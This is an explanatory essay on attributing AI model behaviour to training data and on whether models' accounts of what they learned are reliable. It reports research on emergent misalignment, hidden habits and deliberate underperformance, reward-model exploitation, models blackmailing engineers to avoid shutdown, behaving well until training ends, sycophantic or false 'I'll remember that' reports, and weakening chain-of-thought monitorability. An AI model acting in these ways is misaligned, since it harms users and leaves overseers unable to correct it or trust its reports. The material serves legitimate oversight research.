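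The change from a single training step is fairly easy to estimate. The network calculates a loss, L, which measures how badly it fits the example, and moves its weights θ a small distance in the direction that reduces the loss fastest:

new θ = θ − η∇L

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The gradient ∇L lists how much the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. Now let B be any behaviour that can be expressed as a number, such as the probability that the model ends an email with "Cheers". For a small step, the change in B is roughly its own gradient multiplied by the change in the weights:

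change in B ≈ −η(∇B · ∇L)

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If the changes that reduce the loss also make "Cheers" more likely, the dot product is negative and B rises. If the dot product is zero, B stays about the same.

Suppose a tiny reward model has one weight for shortness and one for formality, both at zero. A user picks a short formal email over a long casual one. The model had given that choice a probability of 50%, so the gradient of the loss is −0.5 for each weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step raises both weights by 0.05. This credits both explanations of the choice equally, so the model still scores a short casual draft and a long formal one the same.

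### Why the rest of the data matters

Suppose the same choice comes up late in training, after many similar ones, when the reward model already gives it a probability of 98%. The gradient is then −0.02 for each weight, and the step raises each weight by 0.002, a twenty-fifth of the earlier amount, even though the user did the same thing in both cases.

The order of training also matters because each step changes the gradients that the next step will use. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of two examples, and let the matrices H₁ and H₂ describe how those gradients change as the weights move. Training on example 1 before example 2, instead of the other way round, changes the final weights by about

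η²(H₂g₁ − H₁g₂)

This is small for one pair of examples because it depends on the square of the learning rate, but it can add up over a long training run.

A later stage of training can also undo the effect of an earlier one. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against what people want. The model became less aligned on tests that resembled the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. Even an accurate report written straight after the first stage would have been wrong about the finished model.

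Retraining without an example would measure its effect on the finished model, but that is very expensive for a large model, and the result can mislead when examples overlap. If a thousand people vote against a chatbot's refusals, removing any one vote changes almost nothing, so each vote appears to have had no effect even though together they made the model refuse less.

Methods for attributing a model's behaviour to single examples are usually approximate. One approach saves copies of the model during training, calculates the dot product at each copy, and adds up the results. The totals rank examples by how much they seem to have made a behaviour more or less likely. An overseer can test the ranking by removing the top examples and retraining, at least on a small model. But the formula assumes plain gradient steps, and developers generally use training methods that rescale them. The overseer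 also has to choose which behaviour B to ask about.

### When narrow data teach a broad lesson

Having to choose the behaviour in advance is a serious limitation, because people may not think of the one that matters. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) to write insecure code without telling the user. In conversations that had nothing to do with code, the model then argued that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively.

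In their slides, Betley and colleagues call this a coincidental discovery from a project on whether models can describe their own training. They asked the model whether it was aligned with human values, and it answered no.

Insecure code alone was not enough to cause the broad misalignment, which did not appear when the researchers kept the code but gave the requests a harmless motive, such as teaching computer security. The report "The model learned to write insecure code" would be accurate in both cases but would miss the important difference between them. In the original data, "write insecure code" and "be malicious" explain the examples equally well, just as "wants short" and "wants formal" both explained the choice of email.

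Other kinds of data have the same effect. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews experiments in which bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports produced broad misalignment in three families of open models. The misaligned models could still refuse openly harmful requests, so an overseer who tested only for refusals might have missed the problem.

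The broad lesson also seems easier to learn, as Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) said in the title of their talk, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*. To confine the bad behaviour to one subject, they added a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) instead tried different learning schedules, looking for a model that fitted the narrow data equally well but behaved better in general. They found no strong example.

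Even harmless data can change a model's behavior in unexpected ways. In an experiment from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), a model trained on outdated bird names began to act as if it were in the nineteenth century. One plausible reason is that these names occur mostly in old books, so they are evidence about the period as well as the bird. Someone reviewing the data would have seen a harmless list of bird names. The researchers did not test whether tools for detecting suspicious data would have flagged it.

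They do point out that explaining such a result afterwards is different from predicting what a model will learn from a new dataset. Prediction is a demanding standard for a report on training, but a reasonable one, because the report should help an overseer predict what the model will do in situations that nobody has tried yet.

### Describing what a dataset rewards

Overseers can start by examining the data before training. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) built a tool that describes datasets of human choices without being told what to look for. For each pair of responses, it converts both into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtracts one from the other. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then expresses the difference using 32 features, about four of which are active for any given pair.

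A language model names each feature after looking at five pairs in which it is strong. Another model applies that name to 300 new pairs, and the researchers drop the name if its judgments don't match the feature's values. Finally, they estimate how each feature affects people's choices:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α + β × feature + γ × difference in length)))

A positive β means that people tended to choose responses with the feature, after accounting for length. The features also show what a dataset cannot teach. For example, if both emails in every pair were short, the votes could not show whether people like short emails.

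The table shows some results for four of the seven datasets that Movva and colleagues examined. LMArena collects votes from visitors to a website that compares chatbots, and HH-RLHF is an older dataset from Anthropic.

| Dataset | What the response does | Change in chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
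| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |

Developers often mix such datasets, so one model may train on votes both for and against refusing harmful requests. The result for sustainability shows how a model could draw the wrong lesson from sincere feedback. Three quarters of the people who made those choices described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. Judging from the examples, the responses seem to have brought up sustainability when it was irrelevant to the question. A reward model could learn simply that sustainability is bad, and mark down a good answer to someone who asked about it.

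The descriptions are incomplete but informative. When used to predict people's choices, they achieved on average 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. Some people had also explained their choices in their own words, and 60% of these explanations matched at least one feature active in that pair, compared with 33% for features picked at random from the inactive ones.

Movva and colleagues then tested whether a description could predict what training would do. They found the LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, reversed up to 1,000 of the votes, and trained a small reward model on the altered data. The model's accuracy on the safety part of a standard benchmark rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%. Its other scores did not change significantly. The votes the tool found had therefore shaped the reward model. An overseer would probably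 find it more useful to trace a problem to a group of examples with something in common than to one person's vote. However, the researchers didn't train a chatbot with the corrected reward model, so the test doesn't show how the correction would affect the behaviour users see.

A description of a whole dataset can also be wrong about individual teachers. People in the Community Alignment dataset generally preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs.

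The method would probably not have caught the examples of broad misalignment. It needs pairs of responses with a human choice between them, and the fine-tuning data for insecure code and old bird names contain no such choices. Movva and colleagues also filter out coding questions, because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is correct.

People who read the training data may miss some of what a model learns from it. In subliminal learning, a model picks up unexpected traits when it trains on another model's output. Cloud, who researches the effect, told Hasson of *Scientific American* that training is more like "growing" or "cultivating" a model than designing one, and comes with no guarantees about new situations.

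### Testing the reward model

Reward models trained on the same votes could learn different things, so overseers also need to examine the reward model itself. *RewardExplainer* tests explanations of a reward model's scores by editing responses. A language model compares two responses and proposes a reason why one scored higher, such as more decisive wording. An editing model then adds decisive wording to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. If the reason is right, the lower score should rise and the higher score should fall.

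In one of the paper's examples, "You can expect around 70% accuracy" becomes "You should expect around 70% accuracy". Both versions give the same information, so a reward model that scores the second higher is rewarding the tone.

The researchers trained explainers on the results of such edits and tested them on 300 new pairs for each of three reward models. Between 38% and 48% of the explanations passed in both directions, compared with 35–38% for GPT-4o without this training. So most of the explanations failed in at least one direction, though they read plausibly. Clumsy edits may have caused some of the failures.

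The explanations did much better on another measure. They correctly indicated, 82–92% of the time, which response the reward model had scored higher. But the explainer already had this information when it wrote them. The edits are the better test, because they produce responses that the reward model has not yet scored.

The researchers also used the explanations to repair the reward models. From 50 pairs, they identified six features that the models seemed to prefer for suspicious reasons, including padding, prestigious language and repetition of the user's details. They added these features to responses that people had rejected and trained the reward models to keep ranking those responses lower. Two of the three reward models improved from 70.2% to 77.8% and 78.7% on a benchmark that tests for such tricks. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data instead brought them to 74.8%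 and 76.2%, so more than half of the improvement might have come from extra training of any kind. The third model improved by only about one point.

Another approach is to examine what a reward model represents internally. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to detect six qualities, such as correctness and harmlessness, from reward models' internal activity. They found that reward models often struggle to capture several qualities at once.

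It is harder to tell from their results what the feedback contributed. With one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, the classifier distinguished harmful from harmless responses 67.3% of the time, compared with 68.6% for an ordinary chat model from the same family. For correctness, the classifier scored 74.5% with the reward model and 62.5% with the chat model. An overseer who looked only at the reward model might credit human feedback with information about harm that the model already contained. A model can also contain information that it doesn't use, as Tsvilodub and colleagues found with beliefs about travellers.

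For systems that act in the world, overseers can compare courses of action instead of texts. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) gives the example of a car that drives straight ahead and earns an average reward of 4. From the same starting point, it could have swerved towards the next lane and earned 2. Someone who sees both can guess that the reward function penalises swerving, or perhaps being close to the other lane. A single comparison is ambiguous in the same way as a single choice between emails.

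Their method therefore searches for a varied set of comparisons. It favours short, realistic alternatives that stay close to the original path, differ clearly in reward, and begin when the choice of action matters. The researchers tested it in a simulated burning building, where an agent rescues people and puts out fires. They learned a reward function from 1,000 expert demonstrations, then generated 1,000 comparisons to explain it.

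The comparisons helped a neural network, standing in for a human reader, predict the rewards of new courses of action, including unfamiliar kinds, although not perfectly. This is the right sort of test, but a network can process 1,000 comparisons, and few overseers would get through that many.

Even a perfect account of a reward model would not describe the chatbot trained against it, because the chatbot might heavily exploit some of the features it rewards and never discover others.

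### Forecasts and readings from inside

Researchers introduced persona vectors in 2025 to try to forecast how training data will change a model's character. To find the vector for sycophancy, for example, they prompt a model to flatter the user and then to avoid flattery. They record its activations, the numbers that represent its internal activity, and subtract the average without flattery from the average with it. The result is a direction along which the activations move as the model becomes more sycophantic.

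Before training, the researchers compare the answers in a dataset with those the model would have given. Suppose the model's own answers average 1.2 along the sycophancy direction, while the answers in two datasets average 3.0 and 1.3. The gaps are 1.8 and 0.1, so the first dataset is much more likely to make the model sycophantic. The same calculation on individual answers gives a rough idea of which examples to remove.

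*Persona Vectors* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, tested it on two small open models. How far fine-tuning moved a model along a direction correlated strongly (0.76 to 0.97) with how much the model then showed the trait. The gaps measured before training also predicted the change. Of all these methods, this one comes closest to the forecast an overseer would want, because it uses the data to predict new behaviour in the trained model. However, someone has to name the trait first. An overseer might well have a direction for malice ready when checking a set of coding examples, but would be very unlikely to check a list of birds for a direction that represents the nineteenth century.

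Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues recorded the activations that each test question produced before narrow fine-tuning, and could predict from them how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. Because these activations come from the questions and not the training data, they can indicate which questions will bring out misalignment, but not whether a new dataset will cause it. They also found that fine-tuning shifted activations in similar ways on training prompts and test questions, which may help explain why the training affected answers to the test questions.

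After training, overseers can inspect the model directly. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* cites work showing that narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces in the difference between a model's activations before and after. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) turn activations into sentences in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of a language model describes an activation, and another tries to reconstruct it from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

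Even when reconstruction is accurate, a description may not mean what a human reader thinks it means. Still, AI agents using the method did better than agents with other tools at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and they could succeed even without the model's training data. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so, and the researchers corroborated these cases by other means. *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of May and June* recommends using such descriptions as hypotheses and checking them independently.

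These descriptions concern the final model, the one people will use. They don't show which feedback caused what they describe, so an overseer who finds a problem still has to trace it to the data before correcting it.

### Lessons that stay too narrow

Developers who try to teach good behaviour often have the opposite problem to emergent misalignment. Lindsey (2026), writing for a research team at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

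*AI Safety at the Frontier* discusses fictional scenarios in which models from several companies had blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Training on similar scenarios reduced the blackmail but did not reduce misalignment in separate audits. It also made the scenarios less useful as a warning, since a model could now pass them without being any safer. Similarly, in OpenAI's experiment, models trained on documents about well-behaved AI performed much like models trained on documents about misaligned AI in realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour.

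Alignment training can generalise better than this. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for, in longer conversations designed to expose bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But Chen and colleagues had chosen failures that existing benchmarks could measure, and nobody had a benchmark for emergent misalignment before Betley and colleagues came across it.

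So "the model learned not to blackmail people" is an incomplete report, because it leaves out where the lesson applies. The same question came up with the email assistant, but there the user could say whether a preference for formality extended to the next recipient. With a trained model, nobody knows the answer in advance. Lindsey says Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability research to anticipate, among other things, how training will shape future models. For now, overseers have to find the limits of a lesson largely by testing the finished model in situations unlike those it was trained on.

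## Can the system's own account of what it learned be trusted?

Overseers can ask a finished model what it learned, which is faster than testing it in one unfamiliar situation after another, and the answer is sometimes correct. The model that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code, for example, correctly described itself as not aligned with human values. Users ask their assistants similar questions, such as "Do you know how I like my emails now?" But a language model can produce a fluent account of its own learning whether or not the account is true.

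Suppose a company trains its email assistant on people's ratings. The assistant has no record of the ratings or of how they changed its weights. If a user asks what it learned from them, its answer might be that people like a friendly tone, which is plausible but wrong if the ratings actually made it more formal.

An assistant can also have the right information and say something else. Suppose its notes on a user read "prefers formal emails", based on a dozen choices. The user asks, "You've noticed that I like to keep things warm, haven't you?" and the assistant says yes. This sycophantic confirmation leaves the user with no reason to correct the notes.

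An assistant may also acknowledge feedback without saving it. Suppose a user who has switched memory off writes, "Never sign off with 'Cheers'", and the assistant replies, "Got it, I'll remember that." The model wrote that reply because people often answer such requests that way. Saving an entry to memory is a separate operation that the software never carried out, so the first email in the next conversation still ends with "Cheers".

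These replies all sound equally sure. Checking the memory settings would reveal the empty promise, and reading the notes would reveal the flattery. Neither check would help with the trained model, which has no notes to read, so researchers have had to run experiments to learn how well such models can describe themselves.

### Asking a model about its trained preferences

The usual method is to teach a model something known and then ask about it. In another 2025 study, *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour without naming it, and the models could often describe it afterwards. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of the tests on open models that are now old. A model trained to gamble on large, uncertain rewards described itself as preferring risk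 every time. One trained to write insecure code said so in 82–85% of its answers. The hardest test used a game in which the model tries to make someone say a particular word without using it itself. When the researchers asked which word it was after, 56–72% of the answers fitted.

This ability doesn't seem to be general. Bozoukov and colleagues found one direction in the model's internal activity that reproduced its self-description about risk, and another that reproduced its self-description about insecure code. The two directions were almost unrelated, and adding one to the model produced the other self-description only 10–22% of the time. An overseer who finds that a model describes its attitude to risk accurately therefore shouldn't assume it will be as accurate about its code.

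One-word answers about risk are also much simpler than most of what people want systems to report. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder task that is close to learning from feedback. The researchers invented 100 characters, each facing a different kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, was choosing between condos. Each character had random weights between −100 and 100 on five attributes, such as ceiling height. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and a smaller version of it on 50 choices per character, but never included the weights in the training data.

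The models learned the preferences well. The weights implied by their new choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 to 0.87. In separate conversations, which contained no choices they could consult, the models then stated how heavily they weighed each attribute. These stated weights correlated with the weights implied by their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. Without fine-tuning, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so the fine-tuned models weren't just guessing what most people like.

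A correlation of 0.54 is impressive for a model that nobody had taught to describe itself, but a report with that level of accuracy would be poor. If both sets of weights followed bell curves centred on zero, the model would get the direction of a preference right about 68% of the time. For nearly one attribute in three, it would tell the user the opposite of what it had learned, such as "you like high ceilings" when it had learned that the user dislikes them.

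Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct statements for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, which by the same rough calculation means the models got the direction right about 77% of the time. These correlations are close to the one of about 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in people. The training also helped with preferences that the researchers hadn't trained into the models. For new characters, whose tastes the models had to imagine, the correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70.

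In the second round of training, Plunkett and colleagues trained the model to report the weights they had meant to teach it, which weren't exactly the ones it had learned. They did this to rule out one way the training could have appeared to work when it hadn't, and they measured accuracy against the learned weights. But a developer who routinely trained a model to state the intended lesson could end up with reports that are least accurate where the learning went wrong.

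It isn't clear how the models do this, and Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether they really look inward. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) offers a more mundane possibility. Researchers fine-tuned a small model to answer 500 questions with randomly assigned words, and it could then predict its own first word without being trained to. The training had apparently linked the word to the question, so mentioning the question was enough to prompt the word. But *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same data, and that their predictions changed when researchers changed the behaviour. That is hard to explain unless a model has some information about itself that others lack.

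### Training a model to report

If models can describe themselves somewhat, training might bring out more of that ability. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, made several hundred copies of one language model and gave each a known habit, such as adding mistakes when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights that attaches to any copy, to make each copy describe its own habit. In a further stage, they trained the adapter to make accurate descriptions more likely than invented ones.

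They tested the adapter on 56 models from a benchmark called AuditBench. Each has a hidden habit, such as flattering users or quietly promoting a country's interests, and was trained not to admit it. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its habit. With the adapter, at least one guess was right for 59% of the models on average, compared with 53% for the next best tool. An overseer would still have to work out which of the ten guesses to believe.

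Shenoy and colleagues also found that the adapter tended to report habits it was trained on even when attached to models that had none of them. They give figures for one kind of claim, that a model underperforms on purpose. With the adapter attached, two models that another team had trained to do this described some form of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of their responses, compared with 15.8% for similar models that didn't underperform. If an overseer thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance of deliberate underperformance, one such response would raise it only to about 19%. Asking again would help less than this calculation suggests, because a model that falsely reports a habit once may well do so again.

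The adapter's reports also depend on the mix of habits in its training. Adding harmless habits to that training cut its rate of correct reports on one group of AuditBench models from 40.5% to 25.6%, probably because it had learned that most habits are harmless. Similarly, if most users want short emails, an assistant trained to report what it has learned might report that preference for a particular user on too little evidence.

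A system can also report its habits but omit the aim or belief behind them. Researchers trained one model to exploit a reward model's biases without disclosing it. On its own, this model reported 2 of its 52 trained habits. With the adapter it reported 16, but it never reported that it was trying to score well with the reward model, which is what the habits had in common. An email assistant could likewise tell its user that it leaves out greetings and cuts adjectives, but not that it has concluded they are always in a hurry. The user could correct both habits, and the same conclusion could then produce a third.

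In these experiments, someone had chosen the behaviour in advance. Overseers worry more about changes that nobody intended. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied such changes in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*. They downloaded 213 models that other people had fine-tuned for their own purposes from two base models, Qwen and Gemma. Using 1,523 harmful requests, they measured whether each model had become safer or riskier than its base model in 13 subjects, such as fraud or cyberattacks. They then asked the models themselves how they had changed. The table shows how often each method gave the correct answer ("safer", "unchanged" or "riskier") for models that were not used in its training.

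| Method | Familiar subjects, Qwen | Familiar subjects, Gemma | New subjects, Qwen | New subjects, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer, no training | 12.9% | 29.4% | 22.3% | 31.8% |
| Random guessing | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Always giving the commonest answer | 64.6% | 53.7% | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| A simple classifier reading internal activity | 66.4% | 50.9% | 45.0% | 47.1% |
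| The model's answer with a trained adapter | 72.6% | 60.6% | 56.3% | 51.9% |

Without training, the models did worse than chance. The correct answer was evidently most often "unchanged", so a Qwen model that was right only 12.9% of the time must have been wrong in at least four in five of the cases where little had changed. An overseer who asked the model what had changed would have heard about many changes that hadn't happened, or got no usable answer.

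The trained adapter did much better, but on new subjects with Gemma it beat a single fixed answer by less than one percentage point. Accuracy slightly understates the adapter's advantage, because a method that always says "unchanged" will never find a problem. On a measure that gives the three answers equal weight, the adapter scored 26.3 in that setting, the fixed answer 22.5 and the classifier 33.1. Yoshida and colleagues accept that these results alone don't show a clear practical advantage for asking the model. Unlike the classifier, the adapter can also describe what changed, and its descriptions were better than the untrained models' in every setting.

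These studies suggest that a model's account of its training is useful as a lead, but they don't support accepting it without a check. None of them required a model to say what it had learned from one particular person's corrections, so they don't directly test the kind of report considered here.

### What approval does to a report

Even a system that can identify what changed may report something else, because training on approval rewards reports that people like, whether or not they are accurate. People usually rate a reply as soon as they read it. At that point, they can tell whether "I've got it, formal from now on" is pleasant to hear, but not whether the next email will be formal.

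Suppose an assistant learns a correction half the time. At first, it says "I've got it" in 90% of the cases where it has learned the correction and 20% of those where it hasn't. A user who hears the phrase can be 82% sure that the correction worked. Now suppose users approve of "I've got it" 90% of the time and of "I'm not sure that changed anything" 60% of the time, whether or not the assistant learned the correction. Training on these ratings favours "I've got it" in every case. Once the assistant says it every time, a user who hears it can be only 50% sure that the correction worked, the same as without hearing it.

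So the report gets better ratings as it becomes less useful, and a company that watched only the ratings would see an improvement. Users can reward false reports without meaning to, because a single thumbs-up usually covers a whole reply. A user who likes a rewritten email also rewards the sentence "I'll keep this in mind from now on" underneath it. Yoshida and colleagues cite research in which apparently harmless fine-tuning increased sycophancy, so it may increase even without any ratings.

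A model can also be wrong about what response is wanted. OpenAI has described models that reason at length during training about what is being tested and rewarded, a behaviour it calls metagaming. In a test where the right behaviour is to refuse dangerous instructions, a model may recognise the test but wrongly conclude that it will be rewarded for always following instructions. Such a model's report could reflect its mistaken belief about the grader rather than what it learned or what the user wants to hear.

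### Corrections that don't take

Models also fail to act on corrections they have just received. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) planted errors in answers, for example by swapping one name for another, and had a simulated user object to them. When the user pointed out what was wrong without giving the right answer, Gemini 3 Flash dealt with the problem in 90.9% of its responses on average, compared with 81.7% when there was no feedback. When the user said only that the answer was wrong, the average was 84.9%, and in one of the four sets of results the rate was lower than with no feedback.

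Repeating the feedback may not fix the errors that remain. *Feedback Friction* (2025) gave older Llama models good feedback over several rounds and examined the errors that survived. Another model attributed 62.8% to 100% of these errors, depending on the task, to a failure to take in the feedback rather than to poor feedback. These percentages cover only the leftover errors, which may be few.

*In-Place Feedback* (2025) describes how experts who correct a model over several turns have to repeat feedback they have already given and recheck parts that were right before. It proposes letting them edit the faulty passage directly and having the model continue from there. The model then doesn't need to acknowledge the correction, because the expert can see it on the page.

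All of these figures concern the next answer in the same conversation, which is the easy case because the correction is still in the text the model reads. Once the conversation ends, the model no longer has the correction unless the system saves a memory or the company later trains on the exchange. "I've learned that" can therefore be true only for that conversation, and the user may have no way of knowing this.

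### Models that reason about their training

Writing a report is also an action, and developers may later train on it. This would matter more if models considered it when deciding what to say, and some have begun to reason along those lines. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes transcripts of routine tests at Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, in which the model considered how its actions might shape future models. For example, it reasoned that a bad action now could be reinforced and become more likely later. Nobody had prompted this reasoning, and the tests didn't mention training.

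In the examples Højmark and Newman found, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals its developers would want it to have. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of metagaming and the pursuit of reward during training. They worry that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well until training was over. Such a model could also give a false account of what it had learned if it expected an honest one to lead to more training. Højmark and Newman don't describe GLM-5.3 doing that.

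Such reasoning could be hard to spot. Suppose a model in training believes the expected answer is wrong but gives it anyway so that training won't change its goals. An overseer who saw only the answer would notice nothing odd.

Højmark and Newman could spot what GLM-5.3 was doing because the model wrote down its reasoning, but written reasoning is becoming less dependable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, says in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

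The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models in the tests could only do this with problems that would take the student at most about 6 minutes. Deciding to tell a user what they want to hear surely takes less thought than that. Recent models are also better at leaving particular things out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often they do it unasked.

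OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that the trend will continue. It found that better basic training improves reasoning without written steps, and that reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards, can increase a model's control over what it writes. Neither finding directly measures how easily a monitor would catch a false report, but both suggest that catching one will become harder.

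### Testing a report against behaviour

A safer way to use a system's account is to treat it as a prediction and test it. Suppose the email assistant says, "I've learned that you want formal emails, even if they're long." A tester could give it new requests where that account and the most likely alternative, that you want short emails, would lead to different drafts.

The tester should do this in a fresh conversation that doesn't contain the report. Otherwise, the assistant may write formal emails because it has just read its own statement about them. Plunkett and colleagues kept choices and statements in separate conversations for much the same reason.

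A result also needs a baseline. The 51.9% in Yoshida and colleagues' table looks less respectable when compared with the score from always giving the same answer. Vague reports are a particular problem because a statement like "You like clear emails" will fit nearly anything the assistant writes. A good check is whether someone who has read the report can predict the next drafts better than someone who has read a report about a different user.

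Researchers can also change what a model learned and see whether its report changes. Yoshida and colleagues took pairs of models, one that had become safer and one that had become riskier, and swapped parts of their internal activity just as they completed the sentence "I became slightly…" With their new adapter design, swapping only the part that came from fine-tuning pushed a model's answer towards the other model's. With the older design, the effect was weaker and sometimes pushed the answer in the opposite direction, which suggests that those models' reports drew less on what fine-tuning had changed. They tested only pairs where both models had already answered correctly, so the experiment provides little evidence about where wrong reports come from.

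Testing has limits. If 20 new emails all match the report, the assistant could still depart from it up to 14% of the time (at 95% confidence), and that estimate applies only to emails like those tested. A thousand successful checks of "I write insecure code" would not have revealed emergent misalignment. A match also doesn't show that the inference is right. An assistant that says "you want short emails" and always writes them has reported its inference faithfully, but the inference may be wrong, and only the user can say whether it is.

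A developer could train the reports on the results of such tests instead of on approval. In the earlier example, "I've got it" was rated 0.3 points higher than the honest alternative. If the developer kept the ratings but also deducted 3 points whenever a check showed that later behaviour contradicted a report, false reports would score worse on average than honest ones once more than 10% of reports were checked. This works only if the model can't tell which reports will be checked, and models that reason about tests and rewards may get better at telling. The developer would also have to make sure that training changed the report and not the behaviour, since changing either one could make the two match.

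It is simpler to keep approval out of the training altogether. When one rating covers a whole reply, developers could remove the sentences about learning and remembering before they train on it. For saved memories, they could also have the software write the confirmation instead of the language model. If the software displays "Saved: no 'Cheers' at the end of emails" only after it has stored that text, the notice can't appear when nothing was saved. The assistant might still ignore the entry when it writes the next email, and the user would have to check the sign-off to find out.

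## Do people notice when a reported inference is wrong?

A user who reads "You want short emails" can correct the assistant only if they realise the statement is wrong. Several of the studies with favourable results so far didn't test whether people would. Liu and colleagues did not directly examine cases where the robot was confident but mistaken. When Merker and colleagues had a robot report what it was uncertain about, it always named the right feature. Wojtowicz and colleagues let people reject statements but had no independent record of which ones were false, so nobody knows how many false ones people kept.

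In two other studies, people did recognise a flaw that nobody had told them about. In one, by Habibian and colleagues, the robot never learned which cup to pick up. In the other, the robot had no feature for shape. Both studies recorded what people thought the robot had learned, but didn't measure what share of its mistakes they caught. Evidence on that share comes from people supervising a robot at work, and from jobs that include checking whether someone has understood a message.

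### Watching for a robot's mistakes

In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise a robot arm that put coloured shapes into holes of the same colour. Each person watched 64 placements and could push the arm somewhere else at any point. The researchers told them that the robot was learning from their corrections and that they would earn more if it succeeded more often. In fact the robot followed a script, and everyone received the maximum payment.

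Half the participants had a competent robot arm, which was heading for the right hole in 75% of placements, and half had a weak one, which did so in 25%. In the other placements, the arm was either heading for a hole of the wrong colour or going to miss the holes altogether. The arm also moved efficiently, legibly or illegibly, where "illegibly" meant that it set off towards holes it wasn't going to use. Each of the six conditions had ten participants.

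Legible motion had no significant effect on how accurately people judged whether the robot needed correcting, although the researchers had expected it to help. Even the misleading motion did no detectable harm. The timing of the corrections suggests why. With legible motion, people stepped in when the competent robot had 16% of its path left on average, and the weak one only 4%. They seem to have waited until they were sure, and by then the arm was so close to its destination that the shape of its earlier path hardly mattered. With so few people per condition, though, the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

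According to the paper, people missed 11.3% of the necessary corrections with the weak robot and 2.8% with the competent one. The researchers suggest that people judged the weak robot more leniently. But the rates don't fit the paper's other numbers. The weak robot was heading for failure in 1,440 placements. If people had missed 11.3% of these, they would have corrected about 1,278. Adding the 2% of good placements that people reportedly corrected needlessly brings the total to fewer than 1,290, but the paper counts 1,411 corrections.

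The numbers fit much better if the paper swapped the missed-correction rate with a different measure, the share of uncorrected placements that were failures. In that case, people missed about 4% of the weak robot's failures and 7% of the competent robot's. This would reverse the paper's conclusion and support the researchers' original expectation that people would trust a competent robot too much. The difference would also be temporary, since without the first 32 placements the rates would be 3.1% and 2.5%, which are not significantly different.

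Either way, people caught roughly nine in ten failures or more. Conditions were favorable, since they knew exactly where each shape belonged, could see where it was going, and believed that mistakes would cost them money. Users rarely have such a definite standard for checking a statement about their preferences.

The failures people missed could do more harm than their needless corrections, because learning methods often treat a lack of correction as approval. The robot then learns that the wrong place was acceptable, whereas a needless correction still guides the arm to the right hole.

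### Catching a wrong read-back

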